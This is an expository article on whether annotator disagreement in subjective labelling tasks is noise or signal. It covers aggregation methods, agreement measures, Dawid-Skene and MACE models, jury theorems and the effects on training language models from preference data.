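# Annotator Disagreement on Subjective Labels: Noise or Signal, and Its Effect on Training Language Models

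## How labels are collected, combined and used to train language models

Annotators are people who label or rate items that developers use to train or test a model. They disagree when they give the same item different labels. Disagreement is common on subjective tasks, where the answer depends partly on the annotator's own values, taste or experience. Examples include deciding whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers have long argued over whether to treat such disagreement as error scattered around a correct answer and try to remove it, or as information about how people differ and try to keep it.

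In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) paid American crowd workers to label 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not offensive, with five judgements per tweet. All five annotators agreed on about 42% of the tweets, four out of five agreed on 29%, and the other 28% split three to two. For example, three annotators labelled "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive and two labelled it not offensive. The researchers slightly reworded the tweets they quoted so that nobody could trace the originals. An ordinary sample would probably contain fewer close splits, because the researchers over-sampled tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers disagreed.

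To screen out careless work, the researchers also included one tweet on which three expert linguists had agreed in every batch of five. If a worker got that tweet wrong, they discarded the batch, and they deleted everything from workers who scored below 70% on these checks. In the remaining tweets with 3–2 splits, they found missing context, anger aimed at nobody in particular and many rhetorical questions, and they attributed the splits mainly to genuine differences of interpretation. They may well be right, but they only read the tweets and did not ask the annotators what they had meant.

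### From five labels to one

The five answers, as the annotators gave them, are the individual labels. Most training pipelines want a single aggregated label per item, and the usual way to get one is majority vote: the item takes whichever label the most annotators chose. The tweet becomes "offensive", and in the training file it now looks exactly like a tweet that all five people found offensive. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) spells out the assumption behind the method, which is that all annotators are equally reliable and make their errors uniformly at random. (Latent-truth models relax the first half of this by estimating how reliable each annotator is, but they still assume one hidden correct label.)

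Dataset builders can choose other rules. For *AustroTox*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) labelled comments from an Austrian newspaper's forum and wanted to err on the side of catching offensive ones. Under their rule, a comment that three of five annotators call offensive is labelled offensive, while a comment that only two of five call offensive is removed from the dataset. A rule requiring unanimity would also remove the Black Lives Matter tweet. What happens to a contested item, one on which a substantial share of annotators disagree with the majority, therefore depends on the dataset builders' choice of rule as well as on the annotators' judgments.

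A soft label records the proportion of annotators who chose each label, such as 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive. It preserves more information than the majority label but does not show which annotators disagreed. If a hundred comments each split 3–2, the same two people may have dissented every time, which would suggest a settled minority view of what is offensive, or the dissenters may have changed from one comment to the next. The soft labels would be the same in both cases, and only individual labels with annotator identifiers would distinguish them. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, found that dataset builders most commonly release only the aggregated label. Some release the proportions, some release individual labels under anonymous identifiers, and a few add background information about the annotators.

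### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Chance agreement inflates it when one label is common. For example, two people who each label 90% of comments harmless at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines it as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

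where Pₒ is raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "offensive" labels but handed them out blindly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose annotators A and B label the same hundred comments:

| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: offensive** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
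| **A: not offensive** | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 55 comments, so Pₒ is 0.75. By chance, both would say "offensive" with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 and "not offensive" with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, so Pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43. On a widely used scale from 1977, this counts as "moderate" agreement, although the scale's inventors offered no evidence for their cut-offs. Well-known subjective datasets have similar or lower agreement scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives 0.46 for HateXplain, which labels hate speech, and 0.27 for GoEmotions, which labels emotions.

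Kappa depends only on the four counts in the table, so it is 0.43 whether the 25 disagreements come from mistakes or from different ideas of offensiveness. B may have shared A's idea of offensiveness but been tired, missing 10 of the 30 offensive comments and clicking the wrong button on 15 harmless ones. Or B may have read everything closely but objected to swearing even when it was friendly (15 comments) and not minded political insults in clean language (10 comments).

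In the first story, B's odd labels are label noise because they do not reflect how B would judge on a careful reading. The second story is an example of human label variation, Plank's (2022) term in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* for differences that remain when every annotator has judged carefully and in good faith. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

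Instructions matter too, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two annotators) |
|---|---|---|
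| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because annotators were assigned at random, the careless ones are unlikely to have ended up in the first group by chance. The natural interpretation is that annotators have different views of what is hateful and can set them aside when they have a rulebook to follow. However, a long rulebook may also make people read more attentively, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

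High agreement calls for the same caution. James points out that it shows annotators are consistent, but not that they are measuring the right thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) observes that a team labeling data for educational AI can be perfectly reliable while sharing a misconception.

Kappa can also measure each annotator's agreement with the majority label, which gives some idea of how many people that label leaves out. Prabhakaran and colleagues did this for several datasets. On the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority, and on a sentiment dataset agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481. If anything, these figures understate the gap, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Some of these annotators were no doubt careless, but others may have known something the majority did not. *Dealing with Disagreements*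 (2021) argues that annotators whose lived experience bears on the task are rare on general crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote will override them whenever they differ from everyone else.

### What a model learns from a label

A classifier outputs a probability for each label, and training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the target. The standard choice is cross-entropy. For each label, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, weight the result by that label's share in the target, and add up:

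H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of label c in the target and q(c) is the model's probability for it. The penalty is severe when the model gives almost no probability to a label that the target contains. For the 3–2 tweet, two possible outputs score as follows (natural logarithms):

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Loss against the majority label (1, 0) | Loss against the soft label (0.6, 0.4) |
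|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

The ranking reverses because the loss against the majority label keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, whereas the loss against the soft label is lowest at exactly 0.60. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, conclude that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is the correct target and a confident answer on a 60–40 item is false confidence. But if the two dissenters misread the tweet, their disagreement isn't legitimate, and a model that answers 0.60 has learned their mistake.

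A developer can get the same effect by training on single labels instead of fractions. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) considers a procedure that draws one label at random on each pass through the data, so that the tweet counts as "offensive" on about 60% of passes. This procedure has the same expected objective as soft-label training. Training on one label at a time therefore does not by itself remove the minority's view, whereas taking a majority vote does.

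### Where human judgement enters instruction tuning

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it often doesn't answer a question it is given. Instruction tuning trains the model to follow requests, first from example answers and then from human preferences between answers, though some writers use the term only for the first step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early account, describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors.

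In the first step, contractors wrote answers to prompts and the model learned to reproduce them, in effect by minimizing cross-entropy on each token. Contractors used their own judgement in writing, for example about how long or blunt an answer should be. Disagreement between them is visible only if more than one contractor answers the same prompt.

In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers according to what people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high scores. The rankings reflect the researchers' judgement as well as the contractors', because the researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. They also chose contractors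 partly for agreeing with them on a trial task, which removed some disagreement before any labels were collected.

The contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, yet to save money OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons. If a user asked whether the Black Lives Matter tweet is offensive, and annotators split 3–2 between the answers "yes" and "no" as they did over the tweet, a single annotator's label would favor "yes" three times in five and "no" two times in five. Either way, the record would not show that other annotators would have disagreed.

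Agreement at this level is typical of preference data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa was about 0.44, close to that of A and B above. Taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This may be because voting cancels out individual mistakes, but it could also happen if the researchers shared the majority's taste. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

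Using expert annotators does not eliminate disagreement. In MultiPref, a dataset in which two screened experts rate each pair of answers on a five-point scale, the experts disagree on 50.1% of items, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which adds that preference datasets with several people's individual labels are scarce. Some published figures look much better, such as the weighted kappa of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Its creators credit this partly to filtering out outlying annotations and high-disagreement samples, so the figure reflects the filtering as well as the annotators' agreement.

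Developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for domains such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through November 2026, lists this as the newest part of the process. Developers still use preference training for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

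### Two questions about the same disagreement

Which disagreement training should remove and which it should keep depends on both a factual question, what caused the annotators to differ, and a practical one, what the model should output. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace the causes to the text, the design of the task and the annotators themselves, and note that these interact. Evidence about causes cannot answer the practical question without a decision about what the model is for. Röttger and colleagues make a similar distinction when they advise dataset builders to choose between surveying annotators' beliefs and having annotators apply one stated belief.

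If all five people read the tweet carefully and would stand by their labels, a researcher who studies opinion wants a model that reports the 60–40 split. A social media company needs a single decision, and if its policy allows friendly swearing, that decision is "not offensive", even though the majority chose "offensive". If the two people who chose "not offensive" were skimming, the researcher should drop their labels, but the company's decision would not change. What a chatbot should say is less clear, since one user may want a verdict on the tweet while another wants to know how people would react to it. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers could not see the setting in which anyone would read them.

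## The argument that disagreement is error

The case for treating disagreement as error rests on a theorem much older than machine learning. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed that a jury voting by majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Applied to labelling with two options, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Each annotator is more likely to choose the correct label than the wrong one.
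3. Given the correct label, annotators err independently, so one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely.
4. Therefore the majority label is probably correct, and its reliability increases with the size of the panel.

If this is right, a dissenting label is probably a mistake and a developer loses little by discarding it.

Suppose five annotators each choose the correct label 70% of the time. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. The figure rises to 90% with nine annotators and 98% with twenty-five, so mediocre annotators can produce very good labels if there are enough of them.

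*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann) explains that when annotators differ in skill, a weighted vote does better than an unweighted one. If both labels are equally common and an annotator is right with probability p on either, the best weight is log(p / (1 − p)). One annotator who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. But measuring an annotator's accuracy seems to require the correct labels, which the developer hired the annotators to find.

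### Estimating the labels and the annotators together

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) estimates doctors' error rates from patient records, where doctors taking the same patient's history may write down different answers. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the Stan statistical language, compares annotators to medical tests, each with its own rate of false positives and false negatives, and the correct label to the disease being tested for.

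In the model, each item i has a hidden correct label zᵢ, and each label k has a prevalence πₖ, the share of items for which it is correct. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the correct label is k. With two labels, two numbers determine an annotator's matrix: how often they call an offensive comment offensive, and how often they call a harmless one offensive.

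If the prevalences and confusion matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each label:

P(zᵢ = k | labels) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i. If the correct labels were known, simple counting would give the confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a guess at the labels and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

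Take six comments and three annotators, with O for offensive and N for not offensive. The vote shares serve as the first guess.

| Comment | A | B | C | Share of O votes | Probability of O after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | O | O | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | O | O | N | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | O | N | O | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | N | N | O | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | N | N | N | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 6 | N | N | N | 0.00 | 0.02 |

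The first calculation estimates the annotators' error rates. The vote shares add up to 2.67 offensive comments out of six, a prevalence of 0.44. Annotator A answered O on comments 1, 2 and 3, whose shares add up to 2.33, so A correctly labels an estimated 2.33 / 2.67 = 0.875 of offensive comments. The same three comments account for 3 − 2.33 = 0.67 of the 3.33 harmless comments, so A's estimated false-alarm rate is 0.67 / 3.33 = 0.20.

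| Annotator | Answers O when the comment is offensive | Answers O when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The second calculation re-estimates the labels. Only C answered O on comment 4. The weight for "offensive" is 0.444 × 0.125 × 0.375 × 0.75 ≈ 0.016, and the weight for "not offensive" is 0.556 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 0.120. The probability that the comment is offensive is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.120), or about 0.12, down from 0.33. Comments 2 and 3 both split two to one for O, but their probabilities now differ because B rarely answers O on a comment that isn't offensive, which makes B's O stronger evidence than C's.

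In the next iteration, C's estimated rate of catching offensive comments falls from 0.75 to 0.67, while A's rises from 0.875 to 0.95. A was in the majority on every comment, and C alone disagreed with the others on two. Agreeing with the others raises an annotator's estimated accuracy, which gives that annotator more influence over the labels. This is sensible if C was careless, but C's estimate would fall just as much if C had a different idea of what is offensive.

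The method is still more flexible than a weighted vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three annotators choose a label but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11, because the label is rare and the third annotator is more accurate. They also show that someone who answers "offensive" 90% of the time regardless of the comment has no effect on the result, because that answer is equally likely whether or not the comment is offensive. A strict annotator who over-reports offence can still be informative, because the model learns to adjust for this.

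### MACE: an annotator who copies the answer or spams

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler account of the annotator. (MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation.) On each item, annotator j copies the correct label with probability θⱼ. Otherwise j "spams", which means answering from a personal habit ξⱼ, such as always clicking the first option, that has nothing to do with the item:

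P(j answers l | correct label k) = θⱼ × [l = k] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(l)

The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. θⱼ is a single number that represents the annotator's trustworthiness, and developers can use it to screen out spammers. The fitting procedure estimates θⱼ together with the hidden labels, much as in Dawid and Skene's model. With four possible labels, MACE needs four numbers per annotator, while a confusion matrix needs twelve. In one version, Hovy and colleagues also add a prior that favours extreme values of θⱼ because they assume that people either try to get the answer right or do not care.

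With two labels, the saving disappears and any annotator who does better than chance can be described either way. C's first estimates, 0.75 and 0.30, are equivalent to copying the correct label 45% of the time and spamming the other 55%. MACE has no third option for an annotator who thinks about the comment and reaches a different answer. Hovy and colleagues concede that annotators who try are not always right, and say they assumed otherwise to keep the model simple enough to learn from unlabelled data. Latent-truth models in general have the same limit. According to Xu and Jurgens, such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items.

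### A comment on which people differ

Suppose 30% of people find a comment offensive and 70% do not, and each person reports their own view correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 people, 27 find it offensive and say so, and 7 do not find it offensive but label it offensive by mistake. A randomly chosen annotator therefore answers "offensive" 34% of the time.

A panel of five labels the comment "offensive" by majority about 22% of the time. The rate falls to 16% with nine annotators and 5% with twenty-five. Misreporting explains only a small part of these majorities. Even if everyone reported their view perfectly, a panel of five would still return "offensive" 16% of the time, because some panels happen to include three or more people who find the comment offensive.

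If disagreement is noise, the larger panel is an improvement. Assuming "not offensive" is the correct label, the average annotator is right 66% of the time, and the majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. But 30% of people still find the comment offensive, and the extra labels only make it more certain that the aggregated label will exclude their judgment.

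The votes on this comment cannot show which description is right. If the comment had one correct label and each annotator chose it 66% of the time, the votes would follow the same pattern. In both cases, the share of "offensive" votes would settle at 34%. If the annotators really do disagree, that figure slightly overstates the size of the minority, because the larger group makes more of the reporting errors.

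Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar situation on a larger scale. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and 500 items with five labels each. On some items the two groups held opposite views. As the share of those items rose, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE remained accurate about the larger group's view but became worse at recovering the smaller group's, partly because one label cannot match two opposite views. More tellingly, MACE's trustworthiness estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with how careful the simulated annotators were, compared with 0.81 for a model that allows each group its own correct label. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer relying on such scores could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

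### Testing the premises

Jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls "correctness-apt". Whether a labelling task meets this condition can depend on its wording. Dietrich and Spiekermann make this point about the Brexit referendum: asking voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country at least sounds like a question with a correct answer. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues asked some annotators whether a post felt hateful to them and others whether it met the criteria for hate speech.

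*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the alternative. Instead of one truth μⱼ for item j, each annotator i has their own truth μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that person's stable departure from the shared reading. Annotators can still make mistakes, but only by failing to report their own μᵢⱼ. The noise view is the special case in which every δᵢⱼ is zero.

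Majority voting reduces error only if annotators do better than chance. Even where a correct answer exists, they may be right on most items but wrong on a particular kind. For example, annotators who do not know a community may misread a friendly in-joke in which its members use a slur. If each annotator has a 40% chance of reading the joke correctly, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. It is right 32% of the time with five annotators and 15% of the time with twenty-five.

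Dawid and Skene's model also depends on this premise, though less obviously. Swapping "offensive" and "not offensive" throughout the hidden labels, prevalences and confusion matrices leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, resolved this ambiguity with a small sample of items with known answers, about five per label. Without such a sample, something else must determine which hidden class is called "offensive", and starting from the vote shares, as above, amounts to assuming that the majority is usually right.

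Annotators' errors can be correlated even if they never communicate, because they read the same misleading sentence or follow the same unclear instructions. If annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority of five would then be right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if each annotator had a 70% chance of being right on every item and their errors were independent. With very large panels, majority-vote accuracy would level off at 80% instead of approaching 100%.

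There is evidence that errors cluster in this way. In a dataset Passonneau and Carpenter mention, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Chew and colleagues studied 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Departures from the consensus varied more from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than from annotator to annotator (0.30). Pay may also lead annotators to make the same errors. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that workers in insecure jobs, to avoid losing money, often give the answer they think the client wants. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the answer is right.

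Defending the independence premise tends to weaken the case for the competence premise. Annotators' errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything the annotators share, including any misleading wording in a particular item. But when the wording is misleading, annotators may well be wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two premises are almost never justified together. A weaker theorem assumes that annotators are competent on most items but not all. Under that assumption, larger panels are still more accurate on average, but they do not become infallible.

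### Where the argument works

Treating disagreement as error still suits some tasks. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) contrast whether a tumour is present, which has one correct answer, with whether a joke is funny, which can differ from person to person. Much labelling is closer to the tumour case, and methods that treat disagreement as noise perform well on it.

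Paun and colleagues compared several methods of combining annotators' labels on language tasks with expert answers. One dataset came from an online game in which players marked whether a phrase introduced something new or referred back to something already mentioned. A few players were skilled, many were weaker, and some admitted to spamming. Majority vote matched the experts on 88% of items, MACE on 93%, and Dawid and Skene's model on 94%. All three reached 99% on a word-meaning task where nearly everyone was accurate, so the gain on the game data came from telling good annotators from bad ones. Paun and colleagues note that experts sometimes disagree too, so these scores are measured against an imperfect standard.

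Simulations designed to satisfy the argument's premises show the same advantage. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid and Skene's model beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, and by at least three when no simulated annotator was adversarial.

Expert rules can also define a correct answer, even when no natural fact settles the question. If a platform's policy defines "dehumanizing" in detail, a rater who ignores the definition has made an error, whatever they think of the post. Resnick and colleagues consider this a reasonable view of content moderation, but they find it equally reasonable to treat the policy as general guidance and call a post somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so. The first view supports one label per post, but it favours the judgement of someone who knows the policy over a vote among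 people who may not.

### One product, one decision

Defenders of aggregated labels can accept that people differ and still argue that a product needs one decision. A moderation system has to leave a comment up or take it down, even when annotators disagree. Consistent labels also make it easy to count a model's errors and compare it with an earlier version, and they cost less to produce and maintain than records of each annotator's judgment.

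Having to make a decision does not show that the dissenters were mistaken, or that the majority's answer is the right decision. If 30% of people find a comment offensive, a platform might hide it on a children's page and leave it up elsewhere. It can do this with the individual labels but not with the majority label of "not offensive" alone, which doesn't record how many people disagreed.

Resnick and colleagues point out that scoring a model against the majority label penalizes it equally for missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag and missing one that 60% would flag. For subjective tasks, they recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the results. Even when a correct answer exists but is unknown, a panel of any size may give a different score than the true labels would. They construct a case in which scoring against a single rater's labels ranks two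 models correctly, but scoring against a panel of three reverses the order.

The saving depends on which options the developer compares. Passonneau and Carpenter paid $0.33 per finished label for crowd work combined with Dawid and Skene's model, against $0.70 for trained students who usually worked alone. That is a good argument for using crowds and the model, but the cheaper labels came from up to twenty-five judgements per sentence. Once the researchers had paid for those judgements, keeping them alongside the final label would have cost almost nothing.

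## The argument that disagreement is information

Munir and colleagues reject the view of disagreement as technical noise and call it "a vital sociotechnical signal". Someone who uses the word "signal" in this way could mean any of three things:

1. Disagreement is systematic. It reflects something about the text or the annotators, so similar splits would appear if a developer repeated the work.
2. Modelling disagreement produces better systems.
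3. Representing disagreement is right in itself, even if the system performs no better.

These claims need separate evidence because none of them implies another. A group of annotators who learned the same wrong definition would disagree systematically with their colleagues, but a developer would gain nothing by teaching a model their error. And if people's views deserve representation in themselves, they still deserve it when an attempt to model them fails.

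### Splits that recur

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case that disagreement is systematic, using experiments on medical text. Crowd workers read sentences with two marked terms and chose the relation between them, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another explained that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Workers disagreed about this one because a reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. Their disagreement shows that the sentence is a poor example of how writers express treatment.

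Aroyo and Welty turned this idea into a clarity score. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of workers who chose each relation, then

clarity = max(n) / √(n₁² + n₂² + …)

A sentence scores 1 if all annotators choose the same relation, 3/√13 ≈ 0.83 if they split 3–2 between two relations, and 0.71 if they split evenly between two. The score was used to give unclear sentences less weight in training and testing.

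Aroyo and Welty also checked how many workers it took for the distribution of answers to stabilize. Across 30 sentences, it looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. This stability is only weak evidence that disagreement is informative, since random clicking would also settle into a stable distribution. Stronger evidence is that the splits varied from sentence to sentence in ways the wording can explain. They also discarded some annotations, labelling a worker low-quality if that worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker.

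Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, ran a sharper test on a task that many researchers had considered objective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They had 50 raters judge each of 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing 14 raters whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, and others with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

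If a pair has one right answer and raters err around it, their ratings should form a single hump, wider when the pair is difficult, whereas raters who hold two different readings should produce two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture that could use as many curves as the data supported. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten held-out ratings. This guards against overfitting, because a flexible model will nearly always look better on the data used to fit it.

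For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight, and the extra curves tended to improve predictions of the unseen ratings. In one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force. But most pairs had a single peak, so the noise view fits most of this data reasonably well.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a smaller experiment to test whether raters disagreed only because they filled in missing context differently. Raters saw single words, full sentences or a whole paragraph. Disagreement grew with context, as the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading long passages could explain the rising variance, but it should widen a single peak in the ratings, not produce a second one. The advantage of the mixture model also grew from words to sentences,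 then stayed about the same for paragraphs.

Two peaks in the ratings still do not prove that raters understood the sentences differently. Some may have used the middle of the slider for "I'm not sure" and others for "this could be true or false". Such differences in using the slider would recur with new raters, even if they all understood the sentences the same way.

### What sets annotators apart

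Evidence from outside the labels helps here, because a careless slip should not correlate with what an annotator believes. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then to answer questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing aimed at no particular group. For the prejudiced posts, the correlations with annotators' average ratings were as follows:

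| Annotator's attitude | Offensiveness rating | Racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Squaring the correlation of −0.57 gives 0.33, so scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators in how racist they found these posts. The scores would predict a single label less well, because averaging over five posts reduces the effect of slips. In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, and those with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less offensive and less racist. Attitudes also mattered for milder material, as annotators with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). This may partly explain why people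 split over the Black Lives Matter tweet.

Annotators' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. On average, Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

Other studies have found that demographic traits explain little. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels in four datasets, covering emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment and inference between sentences. Only one of 11 tests found a significant difference in how men and women distributed their ratings, with men choosing "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often in the sentiment data. None of 33 tests of agreement found a significant difference. The headline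 data could hardly have shown one, because it came from three men and three women, and six people can be divided into two labeled groups of three in only 20 ways. Biester and colleagues also warn against applying their result to hate speech, where annotators may belong to the group under attack.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) studied toxic comments using 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators. They started with a model that learns to predict each annotator's labels from that person's earlier ones, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators into random groups of the same sizes. On a 100-point accuracy measure, the model scored 62.2 for women without information about gender, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. The differences were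 not statistically significant for any trait.

Groups can differ in their average labels even when knowing an annotator's group does not help predict that person's label. Inferring what an individual will do from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment offensive, and the annotators are half women and half men. Someone who guesses "offensive" for everyone will be right 55% of the time. Knowing each annotator's gender would not improve this, because "offensive" is still the best guess for women and either guess is right for half of the men.

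Orlikowski and colleagues' model also had a record of how each person had labelled other comments, which a developer may lack. Gender might still help predict the labels of a new annotator, who has no such record. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) report in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that race helped to predict labels in an earlier hate speech study, while gender and education did not. Annotators' use of social media and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.

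The evidence therefore supports the claim that disagreement is often systematic. It depends mostly on individual annotators and their beliefs, and demographic groups predict it only roughly and unreliably. The evidence does not show that each recorded label is a settled view. Checking that requires asking the same person twice.

### Better by what standard?

The practical argument is that aggregated labels discard information a model could use. In Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study, a single-label model did not recover that information by itself. On pairs where the model's top answer matched the majority, the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the spread of human answers was 0.37. It would have been about 0.03 if the human answers had followed the model's probabilities. Plank also cites work in which training only on high-agreement items made models worse and training on ambiguous items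 helped them with unfamiliar kinds of data.

Plank acknowledges that, as of 2022, evidence was scarce and training directly on individual labels had shown more promise for images than for language. Plank also notes that methods for adding human variation to a majority label resemble regularization, a family of techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model might therefore improve because softer targets make it less overconfident, which would not show that the disagreement carried information.

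There is a deeper difficulty in deciding what counts as an improvement. Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still scored them against the majority label. Suppose 60% of annotators call each of a hundred comments offensive and the same 40% always dissent. Three models could perform as follows:

| Model's prediction | Accuracy against the majority label | Cross-entropy against the vote shares (lower is better) | Individual labels predicted correctly |
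|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" with probability 0.95, for everyone | 100% | 1.23 | 60% |
| "Offensive" with probability 0.60, for everyone | 100% | 0.67 | 60% |
| "Offensive" with probability 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the dissenters | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |

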